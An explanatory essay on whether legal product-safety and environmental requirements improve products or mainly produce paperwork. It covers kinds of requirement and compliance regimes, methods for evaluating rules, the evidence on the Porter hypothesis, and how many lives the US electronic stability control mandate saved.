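# Do Mandated Safety Requirements Improve Products or Only Produce Paperwork?

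## What would count as a better product rather than more paperwork?

In most rich countries, makers of products such as cars, pacemakers and pressure vessels must meet legal safety requirements, and show that they have met them, before the products reach buyers. Showing this is called conformity assessment, which the field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The definition does not cover whether the requirements were any good or whether the product would have been worse without them, and people have argued over both questions for decades. Defenders of regulation credit it with safer cars and cleaner air, and some also endorse the Porter hypothesis, which holds that strict, well-designed rules make firms more innovative. Critics reply that firms mostly become good at producing certificates.

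One reason the argument persists is that a rule can change the product, the evidence about the product, or only the paperwork, and these look much alike from outside. A new rule for children's car seats might push a maker to fit a stronger buckle. It might push the maker to crash-test a buckle that was already strong, in which case the seat stays the same but the maker now knows something it used to assume. Or an employee might write, sign and file a two-page description of the buckle, and nobody learns anything. In each case the firm ends up with a certificate and some extra documents.

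Critics tend to undervalue better evidence. Testing enough buckles turns up a bad one, which somebody can then fix or keep off the market. But this improves products only if somebody acts on the bad result, and much of the dispute over paperwork is about whether anybody does.

### Four kinds of requirement

Rules oblige firms to do quite different things, and fire safety in an office building is an easy place to see it.

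A design standard prescribes a part or feature, such as two exit doors on every floor. An inspector can check that in a minute. But a door is only a means to safety. An owner with a better idea than a second door can't use it to meet the standard, and the second door may open onto a stairwell full of old furniture.

A performance standard requires a particular result in a specified test. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, gives the example of requiring that a building can be evacuated within a set time. The owner may meet the standard by widening the stairs, installing louder alarms or letting fewer people in. But a building that empties quickly in an announced drill may empty slowly in smoke. Firms can exploit such differences between test and real conditions, a practice known as test gaming.

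A management-based requirement prescribes a process. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* defines it as one that directs organisations to plan towards a public goal while leaving them flexibility in how to reach it. For fire safety, a building's owner must analyse how a fire could start and spread, write a plan, and revise it at regular intervals. For manufacturers, the usual version is a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, making, checking and correcting products. This approach suits problems that differ so much from site to site that no regulator could write one list of requirements for everybody. It also makes the regulator's job hard, because a copied plan can look the same on paper as a thoughtful one.

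A documentation requirement prescribes a record, such as a log of fire drills that the owner must keep and produce on request. Even a bare record can be useful. US vehicle law has record-keeping requirements for child seats, in addition to a safety standard for the seats, because a maker has to know who owns a seat to recall it.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for US regulators of high-hazard industries, sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they target one component of a problem or the whole problem. A design standard requires a means for one component, and a performance standard requires an end for one component. A management-based requirement requires a means, planning, for the whole problem. A general duty, such as "keep the workplace free from recognised hazards", requires an end for the whole problem and works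 mainly through penalties after an accident. The framework has no separate category for documentation. That seems right, since record-keeping nearly always accompanies some other obligation, and its value depends on that obligation.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours flexible regulation, says that few rules are purely design or purely performance standards and that most fall somewhere between the two. A car regulation can require a seat belt and also limit the forces on a dummy in a crash test. A finding that the rule worked may therefore not show which part of it did.

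### Three ways of proving compliance

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies, and the authority may check afterwards. The United States regulates car safety this way. According to *OVSC Mission*, a description of the compliance office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency issues no approvals or certificates for vehicles. Each year it picks models, buys the cars from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. It gets equipment such as tyres and helmets from factories, warehouses and shops. It does this to test what customers would get rather than specimens the maker has prepared. An apparent failure leads to an investigation, which can end in a recall. NHTSA publishes its test procedures, so makers know how it will test their products, but it warns them that passing does not guarantee compliance with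 the full standard.

Under type approval, an authority must approve a sample of a model before the maker may sell it. *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, describes this as the EU's system for cars and contrasts it with the American one, where makers can sell without prior approval. NHTSA defends the American system mainly on cost and speed. The agency argues in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* that self-certification spares firms lengthy government testing and brings new safety technology to market sooner. That argument is coherent, but it does not settle which system yields safer cars.

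Third-party assessment puts an outside organisation between the maker and the state. In the EU these organisations are called notified bodies. Member states designate them, and makers of certain products need one to assess the product before sale. Under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, makers can choose a body from an official list. The maker usually pays the fee. One of the big disagreements in this field is whether an assessor chosen and paid by the maker will find much fault. The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not resolve it. It defines a third party as an assessor that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user, and it defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. A consultant under the maker's control therefore counts as the maker, but a body can take the maker's money and still qualify as a third party.

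In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't has to supply more detail in its technical documentation. Firms therefore have a reason to follow the standard even where another solution would be slightly better, which makes the quality of the standard important.

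How regulators check compliance is a separate choice from the kind of requirement they set. Europe and the United States both have crash-test performance standards for cars, but Europe checks cars before sale and the United States checks them after.

### Measures of quality and measures of paper

The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for evaluating policies, distinguishes process evaluation from impact evaluation. A process evaluation examines whether officials and firms carried out a measure as intended. An impact evaluation examines what changed, by how much, and how far the measure caused it. Certificates are cheaper to count than injuries, but no number of certificates or passed audits can show a safety rule's impact, only whether it was carried out as intended.

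Some common measures fall in between, and these cause most of the trouble.

| Product | Tracks quality in use | Can mislead in either direction | Tracks paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Deaths per vehicle on the road | Official crash-test scores, recalls | Type approvals granted |
| Medical devices | Share of implanted devices that fail | Reported failures, recalls | Certificates issued, files submitted |
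| Engines | Emissions measured on the road | Emissions in the laboratory test | Compliance declarations |
| Factories | Pollution that an independent party measures | Pollution figures from the plant's own auditor | Audits passed, management systems certified |

A rise in recalls may mean that products got worse or that the regulator started looking. Laboratory results are closer to measuring product quality, because a machine tested the product itself, but the maker knew the test in advance. Certificates can be pure paperwork. The EU warns makers about bodies that issue "voluntary certificates" in areas where they have no competence. These certificates prove nothing in law, but a simple count of certificates would still include them.

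Quality measures also need a denominator. Deaths in cars can rise because people bought more cars. Measuring deaths per vehicle or per kilometre driven corrects for this.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a good measure of product safety does not show what caused a change. Cars were getting safer before most safety rules arrived, since buyers care about safety, materials improve, and firms copy each other. If deaths per vehicle fall after a rule takes effect, the rule may have caused all of the decline or none of it. UK government guidance on evaluating interventions on business describes the problem as establishing whether an outcome came from the intervention or "would have happened anyway". Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the rule, which is called the counterfactual, so they have to find a substitute for it.

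The cleanest comparison comes from a randomised trial, which assigns some participants to the new regime by lottery and leaves the rest as they were. Governments can rarely choose at random who must obey a law, though they can randomise how they inspect firms. Researchers more often look for a natural experiment, such as a rule that covers new models but not old ones, large plants but not small ones, or only one side of a border.

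The standard tool for such cases is difference-in-differences. Imagine, with invented numbers, a rule that applies to cars but not to vans. Over five years, deaths fall from 20 to 12 per 100,000 cars and from 10 to 8 per 100,000 vans. Better ambulances and slower traffic presumably helped both. Subtracting the drop of 2 for vans from the drop of 8 for cars gives an estimated effect of 6 fewer deaths per 100,000 cars from the rule.

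The estimate assumes that, without the rule, death rates for cars and vans would have kept moving in parallel. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* recommends comparing the two trends in the years before the measure, which helps but cannot prove what would have happened afterwards. The estimate also depends on whether "parallel" means equal falls in number or in percentage. Van deaths fell by a fifth. If car deaths would also have fallen by a fifth without the rule, they would have gone from 20 to 16 per 100,000, and the rule's estimated effect is 4 fewer deaths per 100,000, not 6. The rule will also look less effective than it was if a firm fits the new part to its vans too, or fits it to cars two years before the deadline.

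Studies of products that fail over many years often report a hazard ratio instead. "Hazard" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply danger. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, define it as the rate at which events are about to occur at a given moment. The hazard ratio compares that rate between two groups, among those still at risk. Suppose 1,000 hip implants of type A and 1,000 of type B are still working after two years (invented numbers again), and in the next month 4 of type A and 2 of type B fail. The hazard ratio of A to B is then 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that both fail at the same rate. Most studies estimate one ratio for the whole follow-up period, assuming it stays constant.

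A hazard ratio of 2 means only approximately twice the chance of failing. Dumas and Stensrud (2025) illustrate this in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* with a constructed example in which one group has a constant 5% yearly hazard and another has half that. After five years the ratio of total risks is about 0.53, not 0.5. The gap widens when events are common or follow-up is long, and it nearly vanishes when events are rare, as most product failures are. Bartlett and colleagues raise a subtler problem. The frailest units fail first, and they fail fastest in the worse group, so that group's survivors are increasingly the sturdy ones. The hazard ratio can therefore drift towards 1 even if the worse design has not improved.

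A hazard ratio also doesn't measure how common failures are. Four failures per thousand devices against two gives a ratio of about 2, and so does four hundred against two hundred. The ratio alone doesn't show how the same devices would have performed under a different check. If regulators send the riskiest devices through the strictest check, those devices may well fail more often than the rest, and the check will look harmful unless the researcher has compared devices of similar risk.

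### When more reports mean fewer failures

Regulators rarely see failures directly and instead rely on reports of them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in which a medical device may have played a part. FDA's *MDR Data Files* gives the total as more than two million reports a year. Despite their number, these reports are not suited to judging whether a rule made devices safer. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* cautions that they are not meant for estimating rates, following changes over time or comparing devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm, and the FDA does not know how often each device is used.

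Failure reports can rise even when a law makes a product more reliable. In a hypothetical case, a device fails 100 times a year and hospitals report 20% of the failures, so the regulator receives 20 reports. A new law then requires the maker to improve the device and hospitals to report failures. Failures fall to 50 a year, but hospitals now report 60% of them, so the regulator receives 30 reports.

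Suppose a reform cuts a product's failures from 100 to 50 and raises the share reported from 20% to 60%. Reports rise from 20 to 30, so a newspaper could fairly print that "reported failures rose 50% after the reform", even though the product fails half as often. Had the share reported risen only to 40%, reports would have stayed at 20 and the reform would have seemed to do nothing.

Reports can just as easily fall while a product gets worse. If failures rise from 100 to 150 while the share reported drops from 20% to 10%, reports fall from 20 to 15, and a firm that discourages complaints appears to have improved.

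This bias is especially bad for evaluating safety laws, because a law that requires safer products very often requires better reporting from the same date. Difference-in-differences does not help if only the regulated group began reporting more. An outcome that people can hardly overlook or hide does help. Police record nearly every road death, whatever the vehicle rules are. A registry that enters every implant on the day of surgery provides both the number of implants and the number that failed. Where no such outcome is available, somebody independent can take measurements on a car bought from a dealer, test the engine on the road, or carry out a back-check, which is an unannounced repeat of a measurement an auditor has already reported.

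## Do strict rules make firms more innovative, as Porter claimed?

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in a 1991 essay for *Scientific American* that strict environmental rules often help the firms that have to obey them. Most defenders of safety and environmental rules claim less: they accept that the rules cost firms money, and argue that everybody else gains more than the firms lose. Porter and van der Linde (1995) developed Porter's claim in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, which argues that well-designed standards can trigger innovation that offsets some, all, or more than all of the cost of complying.

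Porter's claim is about pollution rules, and so is nearly all the evidence on it. It matters for product rules because, if he was right, a legal requirement can make a firm better at designing and making things, and the common complaint that rules only add cost would be wrong.

### Pollution as wasted money

A factory that lets solvent evaporate up its chimney wastes solvent it paid for, and may also pay to capture the vapor. Porter and van der Linde treated pollution in general as a sign that a firm uses its materials badly, much as defective products are a sign of a badly run production line. If they are right, cutting pollution at its source should often save money.

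Porter argued that firms miss savings because managers have limited attention and poor information. One producer of organic chemicals believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. He argued that a strict rule makes managers look for such waste, gives firms more confidence that spending on cleaner processes will pay off, and stops rivals from gaining an edge by putting off the same spending.

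Porter's argument depends on the rule being strict. A firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter to the end of a pipe, which costs money and improves nothing else. If a filter isn't enough to meet the rule, the firm has a reason to redesign the process, and the redesign produces the savings. So the net cost of complying could fall as the rule gets stricter, which is roughly the opposite of what most economists would expect.

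Porter and van der Linde relied mainly on case studies. At one plant, 3M replaced a solvent used for coating tablets with a water-based substitute. The change cost $60,000 but saved the company $180,000 in pollution control equipment and $15,000 a year in solvent. The Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker facing closure for breaking its discharge permit, spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its plating water, instead of about $500,000 on a conventional treatment plant. The purified water was also far cleaner than city water, so Robbins rejected fewer badly plated pieces.

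Porter and van der Linde's broadest evidence came from INFORM, an environmental research group that examined 181 waste-cutting changes at 29 chemical plants. Only one of the changes raised costs on balance. But these were changes the plants had decided to make, so the count would leave out any cleaner process that a plant had priced and rejected as too expensive. INFORM could calculate the savings per dollar spent for only 27 of the 181, and the plants cited waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation. Porter and van der Linde conceded that a list of cases, however long, does not prove that firms can always offset the cost of regulation through innovation.

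They also argued that strict rules must be well designed to spur innovation. Rules should set goals and leave the methods to industry, encourage continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and leave as little uncertainty as possible. This favours performance standards over design standards. But they thought a firm that already meets a fixed emission limit has no reason to go further, so where possible they preferred pollution taxes and tradable permits, which reward every extra tonne a firm cuts. They also wanted regulators to involve industry from the start, to commit to a standard for perhaps five years, and to stay slightly ahead of other countries' rules without straying far from them.

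Others have lengthened the list of conditions. Pacific Standard's *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?* includes phase-in periods that match firms' product cycles among Porter's conditions. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, gives twelve conditions, including credible enforcement, an expectation that the rules will tighten, a competitive industry and firms with resources to spare. These conditions are sensible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always find one that a disappointing rule failed to meet. Porter and van der Linde did something like this in 1995, when they discounted studies showing high compliance costs partly because, they argued, existing American rules were badly designed.

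### Why would firms leave the money lying there?

Economists have an old joke that a $10 bill on the pavement can't really be there, because somebody would already have picked it up. By the same logic, a firm that wants profit will adopt a cleaner process without being told to if it saves money, and forcing the firm to adopt one that doesn't will make it poorer.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) made this objection in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, published in the same journal issue as Porter and van der Linde's article. They argued that regulation pays for itself only in special cases and that the savings overall are tiny next to the costs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures for 1992, when the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion.

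Porter and van der Linde argued that estimates like these understate the savings, because accountants can see the price of a filter much more easily than the benefits of a redesign. A plant that raises its yield while cutting waste, for example, may never record the extra yield as an environmental saving. This argument is surely right to some degree, but the true offsets would have to be about fifty times the estimate for the country as a whole to break even, and nobody has shown an error anywhere near that size.

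The theoretical objection has better replies, and *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews two decades of them. One reply is that managers decide what a firm does and have aims other than its profit. A manager may put off a profitable change year after year because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Or a manager who knows the true cost of a new technology may exaggerate it to the owners and use the difference for an easier life or a bigger budget. A legal deadline ends the procrastination and can also reduce what the manager gains by exaggerating.

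The other line of reply still assumes that firms seek profit, but not that markets work well. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two rival firms could each spend $10 million on developing a cleaner process. Each firm's research saves it $7 million and, because rivals copy, saves the other firm $7 million too. A firm that invests alone loses $3 million while its rival gains $7 million, so neither invests. If a rule requires both to invest, each spends $10 million, saves $14 million and ends up $4 million better off, even though both were already maximising profit.

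These models show that profitable regulation is possible, but not that it is common. Each also depends on a particular failure that might have a more direct remedy. Owners can change how they pay managers, governments can subsidise research, and in some cases it may be enough to tell firms where the savings are. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's Green Lights programme, firms volunteered to examine their electricity use and got advice on efficient lighting in return. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years. Porter and van der Linde offered this as proof that firms overlook profitable savings, and for lighting it is fairly persuasive. But no rule required the upgrades, so the programme is better evidence for advice than for strict standards.

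Ambec and colleagues also describe the economist David Popp's explanation for why the two sides kept arguing without addressing each other's points. A few inventions save a lot of money and most save little, so someone looking for striking successes will find plenty even if regulation costs the average firm money.

### One hypothesis or three?

In 1997, economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer split Porter's hypothesis into three versions that researchers could test separately. The weak version is that environmental rules raise innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules raise it more than prescriptive ones. The strong version is that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying, leaving firms more productive or competitive than they would have been without the rule.

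The weak version of Porter's claim, that rules lead firms to innovate, can be true even if the strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying, is false. A power company that has to cut its sulphur emissions may invent a cheaper scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, but it is still paying for a scrubber it would not otherwise have bought.

### Do rules raise innovation?

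Strict rules mostly do make firms more innovative, at least in the kind of innovation the rules call for. This fits an argument economists have made since the 1930s, that firms direct their inventive effort towards whatever has become expensive.

The early evidence for Porter's claim was weak. Ambec and colleagues report that Jaffe and Palmer found that when an industry's pollution control costs rose by 1%, its spending on research and development rose by about 0.15%, but they found no significant link with the number of patents. Control costs are also a poor measure of strictness, since a plant may spend a lot because it is old. Studies that counted only environmental patents found a clearer link. Popp, for example, found that American, German and Japanese limits on sulphur and nitrogen emissions each led to a surge of patents on technology for meeting them.

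The EU's carbon market has allowed a better test. Since 2005 it has capped total emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and firms must hand in a tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Coverage depends partly on an installation's size. A combustion plant is covered if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, so the market can cover one firm but not a similar firm with a slightly smaller boiler.

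Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used these thresholds to compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. They estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting among the regulated firms by as much as 10% in its early years. The firms did not file fewer patents on other technologies, so the low-carbon work apparently did not crowd out other research. But regulated firms file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the increase across the continent was just under 1%.

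Later work mostly agrees that environmental rules encourage innovation. *The impact of emissions trading systems on technological innovation* (Chen, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of the European market and China's pilot markets, and found that the incentives to innovate were generally positive and statistically significant, but moderate. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, statistically combined estimates from 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental rules had a positive overall effect on green innovation.

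Firms don't always use the inventions they patent. Maczulskij (2026), in *The Effect of EU ETS on Firm Productivity and Innovation-related Activity*, measured use more directly through Finnish surveys that ask firms whether they have introduced a new process or product. She used difference-in-differences to compare about 110 to 120 firms a year in the carbon market with firms in the same industries outside it. Regulated firms became about 25 percentage points more likely to report a new process, against a starting level of 51%. They spent no more on research, and the share of their staff with science and engineering degrees fell slightly.

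The direction of this result is believable, but its size is doubtful. Firms that entered the market in 2013 were an estimated 71 percentage points more likely to introduce a new process, which is only possible if fewer than 29% of them would otherwise have done so. Extreme estimates like this are more common with small groups of firms. When Maczulskij measured firms' starting characteristics two years before each group entered the market, instead of in 2000, the effect on new processes vanished and an effect on new products of about 21 points appeared. She also found no effect during the pilot years of 2005 to 2007, when governments gave out so many free allowances that the carbon price collapsed. That fits Porter's emphasis on strictness, but it fits less well with the early rise in patents that Calel and Dechezleprêtre found.

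### Do flexible rules do better?

This is the most useful part of the hypothesis for anyone drafting a rule, and the least tested. In *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, Lah and Kotnik (2025) reviewed the 84 most cited papers on the subject from 2016 to 2022. Researchers confirmed the weak version most often, and they rejected the strong and narrow versions much more often than the weak one.

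American sulphur rules are the standard example in favour of flexible rules. Under the old standards, a power plant's scrubbers had to remove 90% of the sulphur from high-sulphur coal, and a plant gained nothing by removing 95%. After Congress set up a market in sulphur allowances in 1990, a plant that removed more could sell its spare allowances. Plants could also blend fuels or buy cleaner coal. Ambec and colleagues report that compliance cost far less than forecasters had expected, and that responsibility for sulphur moved from engineers to senior finance executives, who treated allowances as assets. The programme still cost money on balance, and some of the saving came from buying different coal, which involved little innovation.

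Zhang and colleagues concluded that their meta-analysis supports the narrow version, but they also found that command-and-control rules (binding requirements rather than prices) were the most consistent and effective at driving green innovation. These two findings are hard to reconcile if "flexible" means "market-based", but less so if it also describes performance standards, which are quite flexible and count as command-and-control rules along with design standards.

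The most relevant comparison for choosing between design and performance standards comes from an OECD survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Paul Lanoie and colleagues analysed the answers and, according to Ambec and colleagues, found that performance standards led to more innovation than prescriptive technology standards. This is a single survey that relied on firms' own views of how strict their regulation was, so it deserves little weight alone, but the result is what one would expect if design standards shut out better ideas.

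### Do firms end up more productive?

Economists usually test the strong version with total factor productivity, which is a firm's output relative to its combined inputs of labour, materials and machines. A firm that has to buy and run a scrubber uses more inputs for the same output, so its productivity falls unless the rule leads to savings elsewhere.

One of the most careful American studies, Greenstone, List and Syverson's *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012), found that productivity at surviving polluting plants was about 2.6% lower under stricter air pollution rules. It used nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, factories that emit a pollutant face stricter rules if their county's air fails the federal standard for it. The researchers could therefore compare emitters in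 failing counties with non-emitters in the same county and with emitters elsewhere.

They then corrected for two things that can make the rules look less harmful than they are. Researchers often measure output by its sales value, so if regulation pushes up prices, a plant looks more productive when it is only charging more. The worst plants may also close, which raises the average productivity of those that remain. With both corrections, the estimated loss was 4.8%, or roughly $21 billion a year. The study does give Porter some support, since rules on carbon monoxide seemed to raise measured productivity, especially at oil refineries.

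Studies may miss some of the benefit because a redesign takes years to produce gains. Lanoie and two other colleagues allowed for this delay in a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec. Ambec and colleagues report that, in that study, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and had more than made up the loss by the fourth. In the survey of more than 4,000 companies, however, regulation led to innovation and innovation improved business performance, but not by enough to cover the direct cost of the regulation.

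Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was statistically insignificant, meaning the effect could not be distinguished from zero. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb read this as consistent with the strong version of Porter's claim, with rules slowly making a country more competitive.

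At least part of the pattern may come from weaker plants closing. Suppose two plants of equal size have productivity of 80 and 120, an average of 100. A rule lowers each plant's productivity by 5%, to 76 and 114, and the weaker plant closes. The regional average is now 114, a 14% increase, although neither plant improved.

Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer found some support for Porter's claim in a study that the OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises. Across industries, tighter environmental policy went with faster productivity growth in the technologically leading countries and did no measurable harm elsewhere. Among firms, in over a million observations from 11 countries, only the most productive fifth gained productivity, while the least productive half lost it. Less productive firms also seemed more likely to go out of business. Market-based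 policies harmed productivity less than other kinds, which supports the narrow version of the hypothesis. However, the study's index measures how strict the rules are on paper and does not account for enforcement.

Two recent studies examined an air pollution rule that China introduced in 1998 for certain areas. Both found that it weeded out weaker firms, but they disagree about whether the remaining firms improved, which is the part of the question that Porter cared about. Lu and Pless (2026), in *Greening to grow*, found that, compared with unregulated firms, productivity rose by about 5% among regulated firms in less polluting industries and did not change in dirtier ones. Chen, Wu and Yun (2025), in *The geography of pollution regulation and productivity*, used a different method and found that the survivors' productivity grew more slowly over ten years.

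The strong version of Porter's claim looks wrong as a general rule. Some firms gain, typically those that were already good, but the usual effect on a given plant ranges from nothing to a modest loss. The gloomier forecasts look wrong too. Porter and van der Linde mocked one by Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, who warned that the 1970 Clean Air Act would halt American car production after January 1, 1975.

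### From smokestacks to products

These studies measured patents, productivity or profits, not whether the factories' products became safer or lasted longer. A factory can become more productive while its products become less reliable, and it can lose money on a rule that makes them much safer. Safety rules were never meant to make manufacturers richer, so the failure of the strong version of Porter's claim is not an argument against them.

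Porter and van der Linde listed safer products among the possible benefits of environmental rules, and they had a few cases where quality improved. Raytheon, an American electronics firm, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It found a substitute that cost less to use and raised the average quality of the boards. But the improvement in quality was luck, in the sense that the rule was meant to protect the ozone layer.

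The finding that rules redirect innovation applies more easily to safety rules. If a carbon price leads firms to invent low-carbon technology, a crash-test requirement should lead them to work on crash protection. Firms work on what the rule rewards, which for carbon is nearly what the public wants, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A crash-test score is a less accurate measure of whether people survive crashes on the road.

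The same difference limits where regulators can follow the advice to set results and leave methods open. A regulator can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, but it cannot measure, before a pacemaker goes on sale, in how many patients the device will fail over the next ten years. It has to accept a test as a substitute, or prescribe a part or a process. The pollution studies offer some support for performance standards where the result is measurable, but very little evidence on management-based requirements, which regulators tend to use where the result is not measurable.

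Porter and van der Linde thought American air permit rules discouraged firms from making improvements and kept regulators busy with trivial cases. A firm that wanted to change its production process in a way that might affect air quality had to revise its permit extensively, however small the likely effect. A manufacturer that needs new approval for every change to a certified product has the same reason to leave a mediocre design alone.

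## Did requiring electronic stability control in cars save lives?

Car safety rules are easier to evaluate than pollution rules, because police record nearly every road death and the model of car involved. The US rule requiring electronic stability control is an especially good test. It has covered almost every new car, van, SUV and pickup truck since the 2012 model year.

When a driver takes a bend too fast, the rear tyres may lose their grip, so that the car spins, or the front tyres may lose theirs, so that it ploughs straight on. Stability control uses sensors to compare where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the two differ, a computer brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line and may also cut engine power, often without the driver noticing.

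A car that slides off the road may hit a kerb or a ditch and roll over. Rollover crashes accounted for more than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupant deaths in 2004, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, the 2007 document that introduced the requirement.

### A required part and a required test

The rule, FMVSS 126, combined a design standard with a performance standard. The design standard required a system that can brake each wheel separately, with a computer that continuously corrects the car's path and sensors that measure how fast the car is rotating. The performance standard required the car to pass a track test in which the steering wheel turns sharply one way and then the other. The car must stop rotating soon afterwards. It must also swerve far enough during the test, so a car that barely responds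 to steering would fail.

NHTSA did not rely on the test alone because, it said, a maker could find a way to pass almost any single test without fitting stability control. The agency also had no practical, repeatable test for a car that ploughs straight on instead of turning. It therefore required the parts that deal with this problem and trusted makers not to weaken them, since every system on the market already had them. Makers had little to gain from exploiting this gap in the rule, whereas with European emissions tests they could save money by doing well only in the laboratory.

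Makers certified their own cars, as they do under other American vehicle standards. They had to fit complying systems to 55% of their 2009 models, 75% of their 2010 models, 95% of their 2011 models and all of their 2012 models. Makers that exceeded these shares earned credits towards later years. NHTSA had first proposed lower shares of 30%, 60% and 90% for the first three years.

The agency could move quickly because the technology was already mature. BMW had offered it since the 1998 model year, and the vast majority of systems on 2006 models already met both parts of the standard. The rule spread an existing invention to cars that lacked it, rather than forcing firms to invent something, as Porter hoped strict rules would.

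### What happened to the crashes

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared vehicles of the same model from before and after the model got stability control. He included 59 car models and 54 light truck models (pickups, SUVs and vans), with up to three model years on either side of the change. Comparing all cars that have the system with all cars that don't would be misleading, because luxury cars got it first and their owners may drive differently.

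To adjust for how many of each version were on the road and how much people drove them, he also counted fatal crashes that stability control could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. For cars, the versions without the system had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 of these control crashes. The versions with it had 986 control crashes, so at the same ratio they would have had about 242 fatal rollovers. They had 98, which is 59.5% fewer.

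| Type of fatal crash | Reduction, cars | Reduction, light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollover as the first event | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| Other single-vehicle crashes, excluding pedestrians and cyclists | 31.3% | 45.5% |
| Crashes with other vehicles in which the driver was at fault | 16.1% | 16.1% |

All of these reductions are statistically significant. They are largest for rollovers, as the engineering suggests they should be, whereas a general improvement in cars or drivers would not obviously reduce rollovers most. Kahane left out models that gained rollover curtains, a type of airbag, at the same time as stability control. The cars without stability control are still slightly older on average and may have passed to younger or poorer owners, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a drop of more than half.

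In 2007, NHTSA predicted that electronic stability control would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes for cars and 59% for SUVs. Kahane found close to that effect on fatal single-vehicle crashes, with reductions of 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks. NHTSA's predictions for rollovers, 71% for cars and 84% for SUVs, were somewhat too high.

NHTSA later extended the analysis to crashes of all severities. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and most of the same vehicle models. It estimated that the system reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 67%. The summary's headline figure, a 51.6% reduction, is a misreading of the estimated odds ratio of 0.516. That ratio means that the odds of such a crash with the system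 were 51.6% of the odds without it, a reduction of 48.4%.

The interval is wide because these rollovers are rare, making up under 1% of the crashes Webb analysed. The analysis also left out about half the vehicles because they had no recorded travel speed. Webb compared rollovers with other kinds of crashes, some of which stability control also prevents, so the true effect may be somewhat larger. The study is weaker evidence than Kahane's, but it suggests that the benefit extends beyond fatal crashes.

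To convert these percentages into lives saved, NHTSA starts with the people who died despite having the system. In 2015, 1,411 people died in cars with standard stability control in the relevant kinds of single-vehicle crash. If the system prevents 37.8% of such deaths, those 1,411 are the remaining 62.2%, so about 2,268 people would have died without it, or 857 more. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) repeats this calculation for cars and light trucks in each year. It estimates that the system saved 7,024 lives over the five years, with the annual number rising from 896 in 2011 to 1,949 in 2015.

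The total is probably too low. It leaves out crashes between vehicles. It also leaves out every model on which the system was optional, because NHTSA could not tell which buyers had paid for it.

### How many of those lives did the rule save?

None of these figures measures the effect of the rule. Kahane's method depends on carmakers having adopted stability control at different times, and many adopted it before they had to. Webb states that the 2025 study evaluated stability control in general, not FMVSS 126.

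The best evidence of what would have happened without the rule is the carmakers' own plans. An estimated 10% of 2003 models had stability control, and 29% of 2006 models did. In the summer of 2006, carmakers gave NHTSA product plans that showed they intended to fit it to 71% of 2011 models. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) therefore credited the rule only with the increase from 71% to 100%.

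The agency expected stability control to save between 5,319 and 9,611 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives saved, or 26% to 29%, to the rule, and the rest to stability control that car makers would have installed anyway.

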